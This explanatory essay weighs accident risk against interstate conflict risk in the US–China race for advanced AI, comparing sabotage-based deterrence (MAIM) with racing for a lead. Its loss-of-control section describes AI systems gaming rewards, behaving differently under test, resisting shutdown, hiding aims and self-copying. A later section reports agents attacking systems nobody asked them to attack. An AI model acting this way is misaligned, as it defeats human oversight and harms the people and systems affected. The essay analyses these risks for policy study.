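# Accident Risk and Interstate Conflict Risk in the Race to Build Advanced AI

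## Two dangers in one competition

Several states, above all the United States and China, are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the writing on the dangers of this competition concerns two possible future kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of them. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. President Donald Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins. China's intentions are less clear, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

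The competition carries two dangers. Accident risk is the chance that an AI system causes grave harm that its developer did not intend. Its extreme form is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Interstate conflict risk is the chance that competition over AI leads states to sabotage one another's programmes, attack one another or go to war.

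A measure against one danger can worsen the other. A government that slows down to test its systems lowers the accident risk, but it may fear that a rival will use the time to overtake it. Hiding its laboratories makes them harder to attack, but also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when something goes wrong. Writers have proposed four main strategies: threaten to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance, race for a lead and spend part of it on safety, agree not to race, or accept the rivalry and try to stabilize it.

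### How people could lose control of an AI system

Engineers train a modern AI system, often by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals line by line. Alignment is the work of getting the system to pursue the goals they had in mind. As Rendall and colleagues explain, it can fail in more than one way. The reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Trainers also see what a system does but rarely why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour in use. Tests offer limited reassurance because leading systems can frequently tell a test from real use and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A system can cause harm without malice or consciousness. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose hill is flooded for a hydroelectric scheme by an engineer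 who has nothing against them.

A badly aligned AI system may be a nuisance or a local disaster while people can still switch it off. Loss of control begins when they no longer can. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system would have reason to resist shutdown. It might hide its aims, copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of Scale AI, describes a fast and a slow route to loss of control. The fast route is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out research fully autonomously and build their successors. Ten thousand copies of one AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace, might make a decade of progress in a year, too fast for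 people to check each step. On the slow route, companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back. Specialists disagree about how likely loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A 2023 review of the evidence found no basis for great confidence either that the existential risk is large or that there is none.

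### Telling the two dangers apart

Two thought experiments separate accident risk from interstate conflict risk.

If only one state existed, it would have no rival to attack or fear, so there would be no risk of interstate conflict. Accident risk would remain, since an AI's reward could still be a poor measure of what people want. Some competitive pressure on safety would remain too, because companies would still have rivals. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive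 who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

Now suppose that many states exist but AI is perfectly controllable, so every system does exactly what its government wants. Accident risk disappears, but interstate conflict risk remains. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. A state that keeps control of a highly capable AI also threatens its rivals' survival, so the rivals have a motive for sabotage in both cases. Perfect control might even strengthen that motive, because an obedient system is more useful for dominating other states than one that may turn on its owner.

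Some catastrophes would require both more than one state and AI that is not perfectly controllable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs set off a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market that lasted about 36 minutes. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, use it as a model for what might happen if armed forces automated more of their decisions, except that no authority stands above states to halt the exchange. A war that began this way would require both conditions, so the thought experiments distinguish causes of harm but do not guarantee that each disaster will have only one.

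| | Accident risk | Interstate conflict risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must err or choose | A developer errs in designing, testing or releasing a system; nobody needs to want the harm | A government chooses to sabotage or attack, often out of fear |
| Who suffers | Possibly everyone, the developer's own country included | The states that fight, and many others if the war turns nuclear |
| What lowers the danger | Alignment research, testing, slower release, reliable means of shutdown | Credible assurances, inspection, contact in a crisis, forces that can survive a first blow |

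The middle row of the table shows the biggest difference from earlier rivalries. One side can usually welcome the failure of a competitor's new bomber in trials, but if a competitor loses control of a superintelligence, the superintelligence may destroy both sides.

### Losing, misuse and structure

Two related dangers need separate treatment. One is losing the race, where a rival builds advanced AI first and dictates terms. Rendall and colleagues count it, with war and loss of control, among the three dangers of an AI race. Unlike the other two, it benefits somebody. The fear of losing also contributes to the other two, because it gives a developer a reason to skip tests and a government that has fallen behind a reason to attack.

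The other is misuse by terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could give a similar group the expertise it lacks. Rival powers have a common interest in preventing this, so the remedies resemble those against the spread of nuclear material: tracking advanced chips and guarding the most capable models against theft. Terrorism could also lead to the same loss of control as an accident, if a terrorist deliberately released an AI system without safeguards.

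By 2019 most discussions sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it for bad ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last link in a chain of causes, the careless engineer or the malicious user. They added a third category, structure, for harm that arises from the situation in which people act. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They give the example of the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so the example fits neither of the older categories. Historians still argue about how much the railways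 mattered.

Structural risk can arise in two ways. AI can change the situation that governments face, for example by making nuclear forces easier to find, which makes leaders quicker to shoot in a crisis. The situation can also change how people build AI, as it did at Uber. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Interstate conflict risk is thus mostly structural. Accident risk is classed under accidents by definition, but its causes are also partly structural, and better engineering alone will not remove the structural causes.

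People disagree about whether harm from negligence counts as an accident. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one side argued that it does not, because the people responsible could have foreseen the harm. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The definition of accident risk above follows Shah's usage. It depends on what the developer intended, so a reckless developer can cause an accident. More recent schemes make finer distinctions. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk as three separate risks.

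### Ideas from earlier military competition

Most proposals for handling a rivalry over AI borrow from nuclear strategy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race in the strict sense, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it supplies precise concepts and partly because nuclear policies that would fail for AI are also instructive.

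The first of these concepts is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and a defensive posture looks the same as an offensive one. AI makes the two postures hard to tell apart, because the same data centre can serve drug research, code-breaking or weapons design, and observers cannot count AI capability as they count missiles.

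Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by convincing it that the costs or the chance of failure are too high. Schaub (2009) puts it in terms of expected value: a threat deters when it makes defiance worth less to the rival than compliance. In simple notation, let *p* be the chance that a forbidden act succeeds, *B* the benefit of success, *C* the expected cost of the response, and *S* the value of holding back. A calculating state holds back when

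*pB* − *C* < *S*.

Deterrence by denial lowers *p* or *B*, so a state expects to gain little from the act. Deterrence by punishment raises *C*. In *Deterring Russia and Iran*, the American research organisation RAND says that the ability to reinforce an ally quickly signals denial, while extra strike forces signal punishment. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme, the idea behind what Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction, is mainly deterrence by denial. *S* deserves as much attention as the threats. If a state expects to be at a rival's mercy once it holds back, *S* is very low, and even a severe threat may not stop it.

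A state can deter by threatening nuclear punishment only if its weapons would survive a first attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the common belief that a few bombs were enough. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers could deter one with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases in extremely strong shelters, the chance that one of them would survive the attack was about one in a million. He wrote that a state needs "a capability to strike second" to deter. Its forces must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy their targets. A force that can do all this is called a secure second strike. When both sides have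 a large enough one, each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first blow, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Wohlstetter compared a standoff in which each side could wipe out the other's forces by shooting first to a gun duel in a Western. Waiting would be extremely risky for both sides, even if neither wanted to fight. Protected forces make it safe to wait. They also let both sides guard against starting a war by mistake, for instance by sending bombers out after an alarm with orders to turn back unless they receive a further command. But he recognized that some protective measures, such as greater alertness and dispersal, also raise the chance of an accidental war.

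A preemptive attack answers a blow thought to be imminent, like the shot of the duellist who sees his opponent reach for a gun. A preventive attack is made when no blow is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues give two cases from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. An attack on a data centre where a rival is training a powerful system would normally be preventive. A fast intelligence recursion would blur the distinction, because the rival could become stronger as soon as the next month.

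A preventive attacker most fears a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for one state to dominate all others. A state might use AI to gain one by removing its rivals' ability to launch a second strike, with sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers or with a missile defence that stops whatever remains. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues, who report his view, reply that mistaken fears of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to attack. Governments' beliefs about the technology may therefore affect the risk of war as much as its actual capabilities do.

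Mutual assured destruction depends on two conditions that nuclear weapons have mostly met. Each side controls its own weapons, which, accidents aside, are launched only when someone decides to launch them. Each side can also wait safely, because it will still be able to retaliate later. Advanced AI may break both conditions. A system could escape the state that built it without anyone ordering it to. The threat of retaliation can't deter an event that nobody chose, though it might deter the gamble that led to it. Waiting may be no safer than building such a system, because a rival could meanwhile gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of a system whose effects would cross its borders. If both conditions fail, can deterrence or any other strategy from the nuclear age still keep the peace?

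## Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI programme

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, is probably the most widely discussed plan for adapting deterrence to advanced AI. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its programme before it succeeded. Critics at several research institutes published objections within weeks, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered them that September.

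### The case for MAIM

The case for deterrence starts from the premise that a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A government that expects one can therefore want to stop it without deciding which outcome is more likely. If the rival keeps control, Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about how fast its AI scientists and engineers could develop new ones. Promises would do little to reassure the government. Russia, for example, would be unlikely to trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even the rival's allies would have reason for alarm, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

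This argument assumes that the winner of the race would be far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and they think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If AI researchers made a decade of progress in a year, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace.

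The argument also relies on large AI projects being vulnerable to sabotage. Developers of leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all this would take time and money that a state would rather spend on developing AI faster. A state that seeks dominance should therefore expect its rivals to notice and stop it, so it has little reason to try. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, so deterrence depends largely on whether milder sabotage would be enough.

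In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that they affect one another, because China is less likely to attack a country that it expects to fight back.

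### The proposed measures

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They propose measures to make sabotage more predictable and less likely to escalate into war.

One measure is an escalation ladder, which runs from covert interference through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on AI facilities to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down and shows whether that step is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that developers may become so good at keeping out spies and hackers that only the threat of a missile attack remains. They expect a standoff that relies on that threat alone to be dangerously unstable.

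States also need to know what would make their rivals start escalating. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an intelligence recursion as a red line, and Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Research in which AI only assists people would not cross it. This red line fits the argument for MAIM because a recursion is the most plausible way to gain a decisive lead and also a plausible way to lose control.

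Under MAIM, states would build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. States would at first monitor rivals mainly through espionage, and could later add inspections and ways to confirm where AI chips are. Inspectors would have to distinguish a recursion from an ordinary consumer service, so that nobody attacked the service by mistake.

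The idea of striking data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with that proposal. Yudkowsky wanted states to reach an agreement first and then uphold it by force, whereas MAIM starts with threats and, in its simplest form, needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM's order is more realistic, because wary rivals would not accept a halt until they could detect and block violations.

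### MAIM and MAD compared

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that rivals see as an imminent threat |
| When the response comes | Afterwards, as retaliation | Beforehand, to stop the project |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Delays or wrecks the project, with a risk of escalation |
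| Attribution | The victim must know who attacked | The racing state need not know who sabotaged it |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war, for as long as the weapons exist | No destabilizing superintelligence project for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work: a clear trigger, visible warning, clear attribution, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that almost certainly succeeds, weapons that stay under control, and a shared understanding of all this. They argue that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the features are requirements for retaliation, which MAIM does not use. They are right about surviving forces, since a state that acts first has no first strike to survive. They are also partly right about attribution, because a state that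 expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

However, attribution matters again on the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, but engineers who find an unexplained failure in a training run may blame a bug. Their government would then miss the warning. A saboteur may therefore have to choose between hiding its role and warning its rival clearly.

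The more modest standard of success requires MAIM to last only a few years, but a single undetected recursion in that time might defeat it.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed peaceful, Mazarr writes, because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes the normal means of keeping order. Wohlstetter's duellists could safely wait only if they had protection, but under MAIM states are supposed to leave their AI projects exposed.

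The comparison with a duel holds only in part, because a state that loses its data centres still has its nuclear forces and can retaliate. The temptation to strike first is therefore weaker than between two states with vulnerable nuclear forces. It would grow as one side approached superintelligence because, as Mazarr points out, a state that built it in time might be able to prevent the attack altogether. That possibility would give the leading state a reason to speed up and its rival a reason to attack early.

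### Would the threat make a state hold back?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had earlier raised another objection. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state may as well keep racing and hope to avoid sabotage.

The notation of the previous section makes the objection more exact. Let *S* now be the value of ending up without superintelligence, whether the state stopped voluntarily or its rivals wrecked the project. A state that races gains *B* with probability *p* and is otherwise left with *S*. It also pays *C*, the expected cost of the response beyond the loss of the programme. Racing is worth *pB* + (1 − *p*)*S* − *C*, and holding back is worth *S*. The state holds back only when

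*C* > *p*(*B* − *S*).

If sabotage costs a state nothing except its programme, *C* is zero, and any chance of success makes racing worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Threats tied to recursion would push it towards less dangerous methods. It would have to divert money from research to defences, and if it pressed on through several rounds of sabotage, its rivals would learn how determined it was. They also doubt that any state would keep racing regardless if it expected so strong a response. In the inequality, sabotage lowers *p* and spending on defence raises *C*, but *B* may be world domination. Abecassis thinks that delay alone is too small a loss to outweigh such a prize, so the saboteur would have to threaten targets outside the AI programme. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which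 is more likely to escalate. He accepts that cautious leaders might decline the gamble even when the average outcome favoured it, but adds that fear could make them bolder than usual.

The RAND objection has a weakness, because it treats all ways of ending up without superintelligence as equal. A state loses its place in the balance of power if its programme is destroyed while its rival's continues, but not if both states stop. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also limit its own in return for American restraint. The objection is therefore strong against a threat alone, but weaker against a threat combined with a credible offer to stop as well.

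A post on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, makes a similar case using game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Under MAD, mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a state that attacks brings about its own destruction. The post assigns a potentially infinite payoff to reaching superintelligence first, whereas sabotage only delays or degrades a project. The post concludes that racing always beats cooperation and that MAIM has no equilibrium.

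The claim that there is no equilibrium is too strong. Any game with finite payoffs and a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. If racing were each side's best choice whatever the other did, a race would be an equilibrium, though a bad one. Making the payoff infinite also settles the question in advance, since even a tiny chance of an infinite prize outweighs any finite threat. If *B* is finite, the argument depends on the same comparison of *C* with *p*(*B* − *S*).

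A state must also be willing to carry out its threat. MAIM is stronger than MAD in one respect, because sabotaging a dangerous project achieves the saboteur's aim, while retaliating after a nuclear attack gains a country little. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the racing state can deter the saboteur in turn. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project.

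Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals for the opposite purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that an ambiguous threat can deter, because nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. Both readings may be correct, and together they complicate the case for MAIM. Rivals fear superintelligence largely because it might undo nuclear deterrence, but until it does, nuclear deterrence protects the country building it.

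Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits a bid for total dominance much better, and that a state which disrupts such a bid is defending itself. This is persuasive when a state openly seeks to dominate, but less so when it races only because it fears that its rival will build advanced AI first, since the two projects may look the same from outside. Existing norms also support the critics' position. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat AI training as a normal activity and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials understand the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

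### Where to draw the red line

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. The red line must be one that a state has to cross to do what its rivals want to prevent. The rivals must be able to explain where the line is and detect when the state crosses it, and they must have both the means and the will to respond. The harm they threaten must outweigh what the state would gain, and the state must care enough about harms and gains for the threat to influence it. Abecassis regards the red line as MAIM's main weakness.

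He argues that by the time a state has deployed systems capable of recursion, its rivals have almost no margin for error. A determined state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. AI's help to AI researchers grows gradually, with no obvious point at which assistance becomes autonomy. Rendall and colleagues write that the work of today's coding agents is arguably an early stage of the cycle in which AI improves AI.

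In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that states could move the line earlier if that was too little time. They add that deterrence does not need an exact line. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable", and people still adjust their behaviour to the law. Delaney argues that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably intrude more often if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

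Ambiguity would be harder to manage for AI than these examples suggest. A state gives up little by staying well away from a rival's power grid, but it may fall behind if it stays well away from recursion, so it has a reason to go as near as it dares. If the line is vague, two governments can honestly disagree about whether one of them has crossed it.

Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But a threat tied to a red line works only if the state making it can tell when its rival crosses the line, and it may need inspections to do so. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, which Abecassis likens to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on espionage to get deterrence started, but that solves the problem only if spies can recognize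 a recursion well enough to make the first threats believable.

### Does the instability come from MAIM or from superintelligence?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so intensely that it could easily misread what it saw. Jason Ross Arnold extends this reasoning in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). If a government thinks its rival will attack as soon as the rival suspects that the government is close to superintelligence, it may decide to attack first, and the rival can reason in the same way.

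Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but blame them on the race to superintelligence. They argue that sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence about rivals would make any such race unstable, whatever strategists called it. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An escalation ladder, talks and inspections would at least give frightened governments options short of war.

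Whether this answer succeeds depends on what states would do without MAIM. Delaney distinguishes MAIM as a prediction, that rivals will use sabotage to stop a race, from MAIM as a recommendation, that governments should help make such a standoff stable. If the prediction is right, having known steps for escalation is better than improvised attacks. But if most governments would otherwise leave their rivals' data centres alone, the recommendation could create the danger it is supposed to manage, because states would prepare sabotage, keep their own facilities exposed and come to see a large training run as a possible act of war.

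Delaney's estimates imply about a 42 per cent chance that China would fear disempowerment and carry out serious sabotage (0.7 × 0.6), and about a 17 per cent chance that it would do so and the United States would refuse to back down. That refusal is the outcome most likely to lead to war, though the United States might simply keep building.

### Which danger would MAIM reduce?

If MAIM worked, no state would begin a recursion, which would prevent the fast route to loss of control for as long as deterrence held. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides down. Researchers could use the extra time to work on alignment, and no state would gain a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime. The effect on interstate conflict risk is less clear, because MAIM would remove one reason for war, but its threats of sabotage could also start a war.

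Delaney sets out the trade-off by comparing a successful MAIM standoff with a nuclear war that grows out of one and with an unopposed American race. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that alignment has an 80 per cent chance of success if MAIM slows development and a 50 per cent chance if the United States races alone. Give every future with well-aligned AI a value of 1, and give both loss of control and nuclear war a value of 0. If *w* is the chance that MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM is the better choice when

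(1 − *w*) × 0.8 > 0.5,

which means when *w* is below 37.5 per cent. If the extra time would raise the chance of alignment only from 50 to 55 per cent, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. People who value a future shared with China less than one led by the United States would set it lower still. The case for MAIM thus depends heavily on how much safety researchers could achieve with the time it bought.

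MAIM would do much less about accidents below the red line. A company could still release a badly tested system, and humans could still lose control of AI slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues prescribe deterrence only against superweapons and loss of control through recursion, and they leave other hazards to other parts of their strategy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with a growing series of separate incidents in which AI causes harm spontaneously or people misuse it. Strikes on a rival's data centres would not remove these dangers. A state that stopped just short of recursion could also automate most of its AI research while keeping a few people formally in charge, and MAIM would give it no particular reason to ensure that those people checked the work thoroughly.

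Some of the measures might even increase accident risk. Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM could oppose the highest level of computer security for AI laboratories, so that rivals could monitor them and intervene with cyberattacks instead of missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep capable models away from terrorists, and a laboratory that is open to foreign spies may also be open to thieves. Delaney adds that a saboteur might plant hidden flaws in a rival's models, or claim to have done so, to make the rival afraid to rely on them. If the rival used the sabotaged models anyway, an accident would be more likely.

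Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Rivals could monitor both more easily than the progress of a research programme, and states would stop long before anyone could attempt a recursion. Accident risk would fall further than under MAIM as Hendrycks and colleagues propose it. However, governments would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI and accept limits on data centres that no one was using for anything close to a recursion.

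## Racing for a lead and spending it on safety

MAIM would keep every state from building superintelligence. Supporters of a second strategy want one careful state to get well ahead of the others and then use part of its lead to make the technology safe. They assume that someone will eventually build superintelligence, and that a developer with a rival close behind will not dare to slow down.

### The case for a lead

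Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a smaller gap is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed most of the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

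Two states that are nearly tied might go through an intelligence recursion at full speed, because neither would accept second place. A state with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the recursion or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. Aschenbrenner considers this possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead.

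Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to bargain. He thinks a treaty between equals would be unstable, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. Under the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, neither superpower could gain much by cheating, because both kept thousands of warheads. He would therefore have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China and others a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States would stay out of their internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI.

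### Speed as a remedy for uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps wants speed for a different reason. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the main danger lies in the years before AGI, when governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other between 1945 and 1962, when they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the period of uncertainty. AGI might then help governments avoid misjudgements, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade. If rivals built their simulations to common standards, they might at least agree on the likely effects of a given move.

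Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use, and she concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may end up worse off. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants laboratories sealed against spies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the same conflict. Kreps welcomes the Trump administration's support for them because outsiders can examine them, but rivals can download them too.

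Timing is another difficulty. Kreps puts AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Progress since he wrote has been closer to his forecast than to hers. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, hurrying shortens it only a little and leaves less time for testing.

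### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he expresses fear of a Chinese lead and calls for a slowdown. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

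Amodei first asks each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. He then wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, he wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. He believes that an extra year or two, used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

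Stefan Bauschard, who writes on AI and education, explains in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that, to protect this lead, Amodei urges Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad.

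Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, yet treating it as an obedient tool of the Chinese state when he discusses China. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard also asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country may have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI in more factories, and this question is harder to answer.

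Stan reports that the Chinese commerce ministry read the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained in the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. The two aims conflict, but they are not wholly incompatible. While American export controls were still in force, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) praised in November. However, a government gives up far less by agreeing to a hotline than by slowing its laboratories.

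### How long a pause can a lead pay for?

Some simple arithmetic shows what a lead must withstand. Let *L* be the lead in months, meaning the time the rival would need at its usual pace to reach the leader's present position. The leader stops advancing for *s* months to work on safety. Let *t* be the months of progress that the rival gains through theft, and *k* its speed during the pause compared with its usual pace. When the leader starts again, its lead is

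*L* − *t* − *ks*.

It can therefore pause for at most (*L* − *t*)/*k* months without being overtaken. The table applies this formula to Aschenbrenner's six-month delay, with invented values for theft and speed.

| Situation | *L* | *t* | *k* | Longest pause (months) | Lead after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year lead, rival keeps its usual pace | 24 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 18 |
| Two-year lead, rival doubles its pace | 24 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
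| Two-year lead, rival steals 18 months of progress and doubles its pace | 24 | 18 | 2 | 3 | Rival 6 months ahead |
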